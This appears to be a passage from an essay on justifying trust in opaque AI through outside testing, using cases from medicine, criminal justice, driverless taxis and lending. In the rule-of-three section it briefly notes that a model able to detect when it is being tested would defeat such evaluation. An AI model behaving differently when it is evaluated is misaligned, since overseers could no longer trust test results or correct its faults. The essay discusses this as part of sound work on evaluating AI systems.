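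Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built this network in 2016 from more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted. The network's area under the curve was 0.954, which means that, given one random photograph from each set, it would rate the "criminal" one higher about 95% of the time. Durán treats the figure as the proportion of photographs classified correctly, which is not quite the same. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. It had apparently found some real difference between the two sets, and they announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

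Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and on social and economic conditions, none of which the network takes into account. He calls work of this kind "just a bunch of data analysis". The network can sort the photographs, but nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal because of their face.

A simpler diagnosis is that the test measured the wrong thing. The labels recorded what police and courts had done, and the two sets of photographs may have differed in ways unrelated to crime. Wu and Zhang tried to control for lighting, angle and clothing, but Durán doubts that the accuracy would hold on a larger and more diverse collection. At most, the test supported the claim that a face resembles the faces of wanted or convicted people in Wu and Zhang's collection. If this diagnosis is right, outside testing can still justify belief without any theory, as long as the test's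 labels match the claim that people go on to make. For example, a biopsy result matches the claim that a mole is malignant much better than a conviction matches the claim that someone has a criminal's face.

On Durán's diagnosis, premise (2) seems to require scientific theory as well as a record, while London denies that theory is needed. But Durán also allows that the output of a system that incorporates no theory can become justified once the relevant scientists have assessed it, for example through clinical trials. Aspirin would qualify this way, so he and London disagree less than it first appears. London's examples still count against giving much weight to whether a system incorporates theory, since radical mastectomy fitted the accepted theory of its time.

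### Commentaries and a reply

Durán and Jongsma call reliability necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result, as their sepsis example showed. In one of several published commentaries, Véliz and colleagues accepted the general distinction between believing a result and acting on it, but replied that it often blurs in medicine. For instance, deciding how many cancers a classifier may miss and still count as "reliable" is already partly a moral decision. If so, people can't establish that a system is reliable before considering ethics.

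In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) agree with commentaries by Véliz and colleagues and by Grote that nobody has settled how much weight a black box should have in treatment decisions. Grote also discussed uncertainty quantification, in which the system reports how unsure it is about each output. Durán and Jongsma are happy to add this to their indicators, but note that it isn't enough by itself. They agree with another commentator, Lang, that physicians needn't become programmers, but think they should at least understand the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. Another commentary proposed that developers publish a system's goals, how they turned those goals into code, how well the system performs and what changes when they retrain it. None of this requires anyone to understand the system's internals.

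In their response, Durán and Jongsma also resolve an inconsistency. The original article lists transparency as a further indicator and calls it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. If that were true, nobody could establish the reliability of a system that remained opaque, and premise (2) would be false of every such system. Durán and Jongsma now say that their view does not require opening the algorithm and that they never meant to rank the indicators. Durán's later work leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so two reviewers could agree about every indicator and still disagree about whether a system is reliable.

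### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys objected that a single error can be so bad that people should stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if the error hardly changes its success rate. For example, a face recognition system that has always found the right suspect might then identify an innocent person.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) replies that the answer depends on why the error happened. If the fault was random, people had bad luck and can go on regarding the system as reliable. To check, Durán suggests running the algorithm again under similar conditions, since the same error is very unlikely to recur by coincidence. This test suits a simulation with an occasional computing fault better than a mole classifier, which normally gives the same picture the same label every time and so would repeat nearly all its mistakes. If conditions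 have changed, as when people began to wear masks during the pandemic, Durán would suspend trust until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the system. If an indicator was missing, he relies on scientific and public debate to reveal it.

Durán's example of a missing indicator is NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán assumes that the system was reliable for everyone else. But presumably she was not the only pet owner on record, so the error suggests that the system is unreliable for a whole group of people. The overall success rate would not reveal this if the group was small.

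### Which figure applies to this patient?

Suppose a mole classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, but only 30 of the 50 that come from patients with dark skin. Of those 50 moles, 10 are malignant, and the classifier catches 4 of them. It clears 26 of the 40 harmless ones.

| Test cases | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |
| Patients with dark skin | 30 of 50 | 60% |
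| Everyone else | 920 of 950 | 97% |
| Dark skin, labelled "harmless" | 26 of 32 | 81% |
| Dark skin, labelled "malignant" | 4 of 18 | 22% |

Every figure in this table correctly summarizes the same tests. A patient with dark skin whose mole the classifier labels malignant belongs to three of the five classes, with accuracies of 95%, 60% and 22%. Philosophers of probability call the problem of choosing among such figures the reference-class problem. It is closely related to the generality problem for reliabilism in epistemology. "Believing the classifier" and "believing the classifier about a patient with dark skin" both describe what the dermatologist does, but they differ in reliability.

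Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman, 2023) cites tests of software that classifies people's gender from their faces. The software was right about 99% of the time for white men and 65.3% of the time for the group on which it did worst.

The overall figure can't justify belief about a patient whom the dermatologist knows to have dark skin. If the classifier were 95% reliable for such patients, we would expect two or three mistakes in 50 cases, but it made 20. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains why this kind of reasoning works. We can't measure the probability for a single person, but we can measure the average over a large enough class and reject a model whose predictions don't fit it. This also fits the view in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) that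 reliability provides *defeasible* reasons for using an output, meaning reasons that further information, here the patient's skin colour, can override.

It is harder to say which figure should replace 95%. Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its classic statement, recommended using the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist, as *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* explains. But the statistics get less precise as classes get narrower. With 30 correct answers out of 50, a standard 95% confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy already runs from about 46% to 72%. If the patient is also under thirty, and the classifier was tested on only four young patients with dark skin and got three right, the interval runs from about 30% to 95%, which gives almost no information.

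Using wider classes doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the classifier was right about 98% of all patients under thirty. The patient then belongs to one class with an accuracy of 98% and another with 60%, and neither class contains the other. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) defines the reference-class problem as this situation, in which there is no unambiguous probability to assign. It also warns that some classes are inappropriate, and describes a woman at a club who inferred a man's role there from the race of the attendants, when his clothes would have been a better guide. A clinic that separates its test results by skin colour isn't making that mistake, because its conclusion is about the classifier, not the patient's character or position.

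Buijsman offers the most developed reply on behalf of reliabilists. He points out that almost no machine learning system is reliable over all possible inputs. One image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions but misclassified 97% of their possible poses, and labelled a tilted motor scooter a parachute with high confidence. He argues that people can still get justified beliefs from such systems in ordinary use, so reliability must be relative to a smaller range of cases. He proposes to count only inputs similar to the actual one and outputs with similar content, and he requires that the reliability in that range not be accidental. For the patient in the example, this means looking at pictures of moles on similar skin and separating the cases that concern "malignant" from those that concern "harmless". Buijsman would also count the malignant moles that the classifier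 missed. These matter a great deal to a clinic choosing a classifier, but less to a patient who has the label "malignant" and wants to know whether to believe it.

The difficulty with this proposal is saying what makes two inputs similar. Buijsman suggests a mathematical measure of distance between inputs. But he also mentions a network that labelled a picture of a yellow bus an ostrich after changes so small that the two pictures look alike to a person and must count as close on almost any such measure. Choosing the right range of inputs would ideally involve knowing which pictures the network treats alike. That is a fact about its internals, so opacity still matters, even though the appeal to reliability was supposed to make it irrelevant.

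Others doubt that there is a problem to solve. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that people can simply choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets they care about. A method is calibrated on a set if, for example, 20% of the members it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. But somebody still has to choose the sets. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that calibration within groups does not show what a score means for an individual, and that anyone who knew the right class for each individual could look up its frequency and would not need calibration for this purpose.

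A better reply is that everyone faces the reference-class problem. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's view that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of it. Interpretable models have it too. A lender can fully understand a loan scorecard that still predicts badly for recent immigrants, and has to count its errors to find out how badly. The problem is therefore no reason to reject opaque systems in general, but it does make them harder to use well. Someone who can read the scorecard may notice that it gives a lot of weight to years of credit history, and think of checking immigrants in particular. Someone with a black box has to think of that group without this clue.

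Knowing how developers made a system can partly replace an explanation of its outputs. If the dermatologist knows that nearly all the training pictures showed fair skin, she has a reason to trust the 60% accuracy for dark skin and disregard the 98% for young patients, most of whom presumably had fair skin too. This partly explains the classifier's errors, but it comes from the training data, which Robbins already wanted people to know about. A clinic could then exclude patients with dark skin from the envelope, which would raise the accuracy for everyone left to 97% and leave the excluded patients with whatever care they had before. Or it could ask the developers to retrain the classifier on more suitable pictures and test it properly on this group. If the accuracy were still around 60%, they would need about 370 test pictures of dark skin, instead of 50, to measure it to within five percentage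 points.

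## What outside tests can and cannot show

People can test an opaque system from outside either by checking each output before anyone acts on it or by checking a sample of outputs and inferring how the system will perform in future. The 50 pictures of dark skin in the last example were a sample, and almost every test of an AI system that affects people uses one. Checking every output gives much stronger evidence but is rarely possible.

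### Checking every output

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (November 2026), the mathematician Gil Kalai reported that an AI disproof had passed Lean, a proof checker. Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. People can therefore know that the disproof is correct without knowing how the model found it, even if the model was guessing. They still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches the denial of the conjecture, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a different statement.

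Some mathematical outputs are easy to check even without a proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture was, roughly, that a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another such map if a determinant calculated from the first map's derivatives is a nonzero constant. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes a counterexample that Levent Alpöge announced in July 2026, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the map fits into a single social media post. Its determinant is always −2, yet it sends several inputs to the same output, so nothing can reverse it. Anyone who knows some calculus can work out the determinant and try the inputs. Ramos and colleagues also verified the counterexample in Isabelle, another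 proof checker.

With a check like this, the opaque model's error rate hardly matters. If it produced 99 faulty proofs for every correct one, the checker would reject the 99, and the mathematicians would lose only some computing time. They need to trust only the checker, whose rules they can read.

Few decisions about people can be checked like this. A proof contains everything needed to check it, but a loan application doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. The bank can find out only by lending the money. A biopsy can check a classifier's label for a mole, but a clinic that biopsied every mole wouldn't need the classifier. In practice the clinic would biopsy only the moles labelled malignant, so it would discover false alarms within days but missed cancers, the worst errors, much later, if at all. Some decisions have no agreed right answer. For example, nobody has a formal definition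 of a fair place in a hospital queue that a program could apply. The Danish case workers who check for signatures are in an unusually good position, because the right answer is on the page.

### The rule of three

Suppose a clinic tests a mole classifier on 300 moles and it gets every one right. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of doing this well. So the clinic can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out error rates much lower than that.

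The general version of this calculation is the rule of three. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is approximately 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the clinic goes on to examine 20,000 moles a year, its perfect test result is compatible with 200 mistakes a year. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the clinic would need to test 30,000 moles without a mistake.

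When failures are rare, as road deaths are, it takes a lot of testing to show that a system is safe enough. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) gives the American death rate for 2025 as 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 273 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would have about a one in twenty chance of having none. Showing that the fleet was at least twice as safe would take twice the distance without a death. If one person died along the way, showing that the fleet was no worse than human drivers would take about 431 million miles.

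The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that future cases resemble them, but neither is guaranteed. If all 300 photographs came from one camera, they are poor evidence about another camera. Strictly speaking, testers also have to start counting again with each new version of the software. If a model can detect when people are testing it, the second assumption fails altogether. Even after a perfect test, a tester's uncertainty is therefore at least 3/*n*, and usually greater.

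### Driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026, according to the company. That is almost the same distance as in the calculation above, but the rule for a perfect record doesn't apply, because at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of one in September 2025 and fell, and how another car then hit the motorcyclist and fled. Waymo was hardly to blame, but crash statistics for human drivers also include crashes that weren't their fault. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

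Injuries are common enough to compare. The table combines Waymo's figures with those in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund.

| Crashes per million miles | Source | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
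| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

Waymo compares its taxis with passenger vehicles driven by people in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

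Self-driving car companies have had to tell the federal regulator about trivial incidents that a person would never report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. None of the 64 was fatal. But human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one.

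The choice of human drivers makes a large difference to the comparison. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo put it at 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo gives extra weight to the busy streets where its taxis drive, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars did much better than the humans in both comparisons, with 76% fewer injury crashes in one and 90% fewer in the other. But a system only slightly safer than people could look better or worse than them depending on which drivers the testers chose.

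Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to get hurt. This can't explain most of the difference, since crashes in which airbags opened fell by about as much as injuries, and Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The figures cover surface streets in cities with little snow, and they combine many versions of the software. They also compare the taxis with average human drivers, who are sometimes drunk or distracted, and Teoh and colleagues point out that doing better than them does not make a car "safe". The results also don't apply to driverless cars in general. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies don't have to publish their cars' mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

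A good average can also hide a specific fault, which is the reference-class problem again. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the software. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Injury figures could look excellent despite this fault until a car hit a child, because they don't count cars that pass a school bus without hitting anyone.

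In at least one of these cases, a person shared the fault with the network. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Testing only the software would have missed this failure, because the assistants are also part of the system that carries passengers.

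Robbins would have kept cars like these off ordinary streets because nobody can build a full envelope for them. The injury record is strong evidence against that verdict, at least for Waymo's taxis in the cities where they already operate. It also partly answers his worry that people can't test open-ended systems before using them. In 2020 Waymo drove only about 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix, a distance over which a human driver would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of an injury crash. In 2024 it drove 20.9 million miles there. Expanding in stages kept the possible harm small while the evidence was weak. Waymo has also narrowed the limits when it found a problem. In May 2026 it stopped carrying passengers on freeways while it worked on how the cars handle construction sites.

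### A mammography trial

If a woman gets a normal result from breast cancer screening and a doctor diagnoses the disease before her next screening, the first screening may have missed it. These are called interval cancers, and they tend to be more aggressive than the cancers screening finds. The Swedish MASAI trial used them as its main measure of whether AI could safely take over part of radiologists' work.

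*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. The researchers then followed the women for two years.

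| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that screening with AI would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of standard screening. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI screening passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, at 82 compared with 93, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that interval cancers did not become much more common, even though radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

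The evidence that AI helped find cancers is better. The difference between 80.5% and 73.8% was statistically significant, and Lund University reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers. Some of these might never have caused trouble, as with any screening that finds more. If most of the extra cancers had been dangerous, we would expect a clearer fall in interval cancers, but the trial was too small to tell. England began a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

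MASAI is good evidence for premise (2) because it tested the radiologists and the AI together, in ordinary screening, against the care the women would otherwise have had. The Copenhagen trial of the cardiac-arrest detector shows why it matters to test people and AI together. The detector was more sensitive than the dispatchers but changed little of what they did. But MASAI's result covers only the arrangement the researchers tested in Sweden. Scimex's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses* lists the limits: one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine, and radiologists with moderate to high experience. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial does not support letting the AI work alone.

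### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had much weaker evidence for a sepsis alarm from Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, which repeatedly scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis. It was a form of logistic regression, which people can often follow, so it was opaque mainly because Epic kept the details secret. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

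*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve was only 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%) at the hospital's alert threshold. It would still have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts would have been for patients with sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

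Epic disputed the analysis, but in 2022 the news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), also working with Michigan data, found one likely reason for the poor performance. When they counted only the scores from before doctors began to suspect and treat sepsis, the model did about as well as chance. Much of its apparent predictive ability seems to have come from signs in the record that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

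Wong and colleagues discovered how badly the model performed by comparing its scores with patients' records, without looking inside it. The episode is evidence for outside testing and against relying on the seller's own tests. It also shows that a test can come too late, since many hospitals had been using the alarm for years. Any of them could have made the same comparison before using the alarm, by running the model for a few months with the alerts switched off.

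### Asthma and pneumonia

A pneumonia model from the 1990s also reflected what doctors were doing, with potentially worse consequences. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an effort to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, but another model trained on the same records produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia.

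Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients in the records. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where good treatment lowered their death rate. The researchers concluded that the neural network had surely learned the same pattern, and decided not to use it on patients. The network might also have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed.

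A pattern like this is often called a *shortcut*. It correlates with the right answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. Here, using the model would have changed the conditions, because a hospital that followed its scores would have sent people with asthma home.

Testing the network on more of the same data would not have caught this. Suppose that 5% of the asthma patients in the records died, compared with 11% of the others, and that 20% of the asthma patients would have died without intensive care. The network predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma. The developers test it on records they had set aside and examine the asthma patients separately. The prediction still looks right, because 5% of those patients died too. Ten times as many records from the same hospitals would only confirm it more precisely. The developers can't discover the 20% risk from these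 records, because every asthma patient in them received intensive care.

A different kind of outside test could have caught it. A tester could change only the asthma entry in a patient's record from "no" to "yes" and see the predicted risk fall, which any doctor would find suspicious. The records had 46 entries per patient, so changing each one in turn would be quick. But a shortcut can also depend on a combination of entries, and 46 entries form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. Photographs are even harder to test because they have no list of entries to work through. A tester can photograph the same mole with and without ink to check whether a mole classifier responds to the marks doctors draw around suspicious moles, but only if the tester already suspects that the ink matters.

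London denies that the asthma case shows a need for interpretable models. The network was correct about who was most likely to die given the usual care, and a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more than that. Using it to decide who could safely get less would have been a mistake. This is one reason London wants to work out which decisions each system's data can support, and then restrict the system to the tasks it has been tested on. He also warns that readable models can mislead people into treating a plausible association as a cause.

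This diagnosis seems right, but the advice is harder to follow than it sounds. London suggests that a model with full information about treatment would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. It could learn this only if some asthma patients in the data had gone without intensive care. Testing the actual decision would require a trial in which hospitals sent low-scoring patients home, including some with asthma. To protect those patients, the researchers would have had to suspect the problem beforehand, and in the real project they suspected it because they had a model they could read. This suggests building a readable model alongside the opaque one to find out what to test for, though it doesn't show that hospitals should *use* the readable one.

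### Finding bias from outside

Tests on the same data failed in the asthma case because the records contained no independent measure of how much care patients needed. Testers who have such a measure can find subtle faults from outside. The best-known example is Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

American hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The researchers obtained the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large hospital and compared them with the patients' medical records. Among patients with the same score, the Black patients were sicker. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions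 and White patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those above the cut-off instead of 17.7%.

The developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so Black patients' scores were too low. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a tester who checked it only against cost would have passed it. The researchers found the bias by checking the scores against patients' health, which the programmes were meant to improve. They then worked with the developer to try a version trained to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

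The researchers found this bias without following the algorithm's computations. Looking at its inputs might even have falsely reassured them, because race was not one of the inputs. To explain the bias, they needed to know what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, but a company can disclose that about any system. They also needed each patient's race and medical history, because they could not have detected the bias from the scores alone. A bank would struggle to get the equivalent information to run the same test on its loan model, and may not even record its applicants' race.

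## Opaque AI compared with simpler models and with human judgement

Even if a hospital knows exactly how often its opaque model makes mistakes, it could still be wrong to use the model because a better option is available. Premise (3) is that there is no better option. To test this premise, we have to compare the opaque model with an interpretable model, with the same opaque model plus a post hoc explanation, and with a human expert.

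### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a more complicated model is necessarily more accurate. She argues that a neural network and a short list of rules often perform about equally on well-prepared structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of missed payments.

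Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with a model that the CORELS algorithm produced from data from Broward County, Florida. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, the two models had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases.

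The extra factors also create more opportunities for mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3% of forms with three entries. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, which the judge is supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Anyone who read the short list of rules would notice the same omission at once.

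COMPAS is a weaker example of opaque AI than it looks, though. Experts designed it by hand, and its opacity comes from secrecy rather than complexity. The comparison shows that the courts gained no accuracy from using a secret model with 130 factors, but not that three rules would match a neural network trained on the same records. For that, Rudin relies on other studies, which found that standard and interpretable machine learning methods predict reoffending about equally well.

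Rudin's other argument comes from her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. When her team ran different algorithms on a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But because the researchers could read their models, they discovered problems in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones. If this is typical, contests that give every method the same fixed dataset underrate interpretable models.

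Rudin proposes for discussion a rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. This is narrower than excluding them from medicine altogether, which is what Durán and Jongsma say she wants. A weaker version of the rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. Rudin therefore accepts that premise (3) could be true of some system, though she hadn't come across a high-stakes case where it was.

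### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Early comparisons mostly supported Rudin. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared black boxes with interpretable models on two public tasks: finding Portuguese students at risk of failing, and estimating house values near Seattle so that tax inspectors know which homes to visit. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate overall. The black boxes did better only on a more specific measure, the share of correct predictions among the 25% of cases the model scored highest. This exception is important because a school that can afford to tutor only a quarter of its students needs to know how many of those selected are really at risk.

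Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven generalised additive models against seven common machine learning models on 20 tables of data. An additive model has a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a doctor can see from the curve for age how much it raises the predicted risk. The study found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

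Newer benchmarks are less favourable to interpretable models. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods by how often they beat one another on a collection of tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a larger benchmark called BeyondArena. Both benchmarks use Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven.

| Benchmark | Top opaque model | Top interpretable model listed | How often the opaque model should win |
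|---|---|---|---|
| *TabArena* | RealMLP, 1,569 | Explainable boosting machine, 1,292 | 83% |
| BeyondArena, predicting categories | Kumo-Tabular, 1,405 | Linear, 949 | 93% |
| BeyondArena, predicting quantities | Kumo-Tabular, 1,498 | Linear, 793 | 98% |

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model and a stronger competitor than a linear one, so the 2026 rows probably make interpretable models look further behind than they are. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a new type of network that developers train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. It can then make predictions about a new table without further training.

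Elo ratings show how often a model wins but not by how much. In *TabArena*, the best method for each table had on average 14% less error than the explainable boosting machine and 6% less than RealMLP. That is a real difference, though it would hardly matter in some uses. Opacity also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In BeyondArena's category tasks, linear models rated about as high as random forests, an opaque method that Rudin mentioned in 2018. Boosted trees, which she also mentioned, rated roughly 200 points higher.

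These are averages over many tables and may not hold for a deployer's own data. Even the linear models won 29% of their comparisons on predicting categories. To show that premise (3) is true of its loan model, a bank would have to try several interpretable models, because it can't assume that the first one it tries is the best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables and found no stable ranking among them for predicting categories. They also found that methods designed to produce very small models take much longer to train. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, the analysts' and computers' time costs less than a flawed model does.

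Some researchers are trying to make the new opaque models partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model in which each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. A lender could see which past borrowers counted towards a prediction and how heavily. Across 55 tables, the model was 82.88% accurate, within 0.2% of the opaque model it builds on. For a lender with 10,000 applications a year, that would mean about 20 more mistakes. But a neural network still computes the weights, so the lender would not learn why it treated a past borrower and an applicant as alike.

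*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) says that interpretable models are difficult to build for images and text, and that an equally good simple model may sometimes not exist. Each column of a loan table means something by itself, but a single pixel in a photograph of a mole doesn't, so nobody could write a useful list of rules about pixels. Rudin agrees that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks developers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy, for example with networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of earlier ones. A dermatologist could then see that the network had matched the edge of this mole to the edge of a known melanoma, but not what made the two edges similar to the network.

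So premise (3) is much easier to defend for the mole classifier than for the loan model. If a lender could use an interpretable model that performs equally well, it needs another reason to use the opaque one. It might say that secrecy stops applicants from gaming the system. Rudin replies that if a credit score measured the right things, applicants would raise it by becoming better borrowers. The lender might also say that the opaque model is cheaper to build, but that benefits the lender while the applicants bear the risk of undetected faults.

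The lender has a better defence if nobody would understand the interpretable model. Bell and colleagues asked people to predict a model's output and to identify the input that mattered most to it. Participants did no better with interpretable models than with black boxes. When shown a decision tree, they often chose the input at the top, whether or not it was the most important. This suggests that a busy case worker may not understand an interpretable model at a glance. The study is weaker evidence about developers and auditors, who can study a model for weeks. Developers in the pneumonia project discovered the asthma problem by reading a model.

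### LIME and SHAP

A deployer could also keep the opaque model and add explanations. Babic and colleagues discuss the two leading methods, LIME and SHAP, through the example of Steve, a loan applicant whom a black box has turned down.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of Steve's application, with a little more income or a little less debt, for example, and runs them through the black box. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The explanation is the numbers in that formula, which show how much each input seems to matter for applicants very like Steve.

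SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose the average applicant's predicted risk of default is 10% and Steve's is 30%. His low income alone would raise the prediction from 10% to 14%, and his debts alone would raise it to 18%. Income therefore contributes 4 points if it is added first, but 12 points (from 18% to 30%) if it is added after the debts. SHAP averages the two and gives income 8 points. By the same method, debts get 12 points, the average of 8 and 16. Together, they account for the 20 points that separate Steve from the average applicant.

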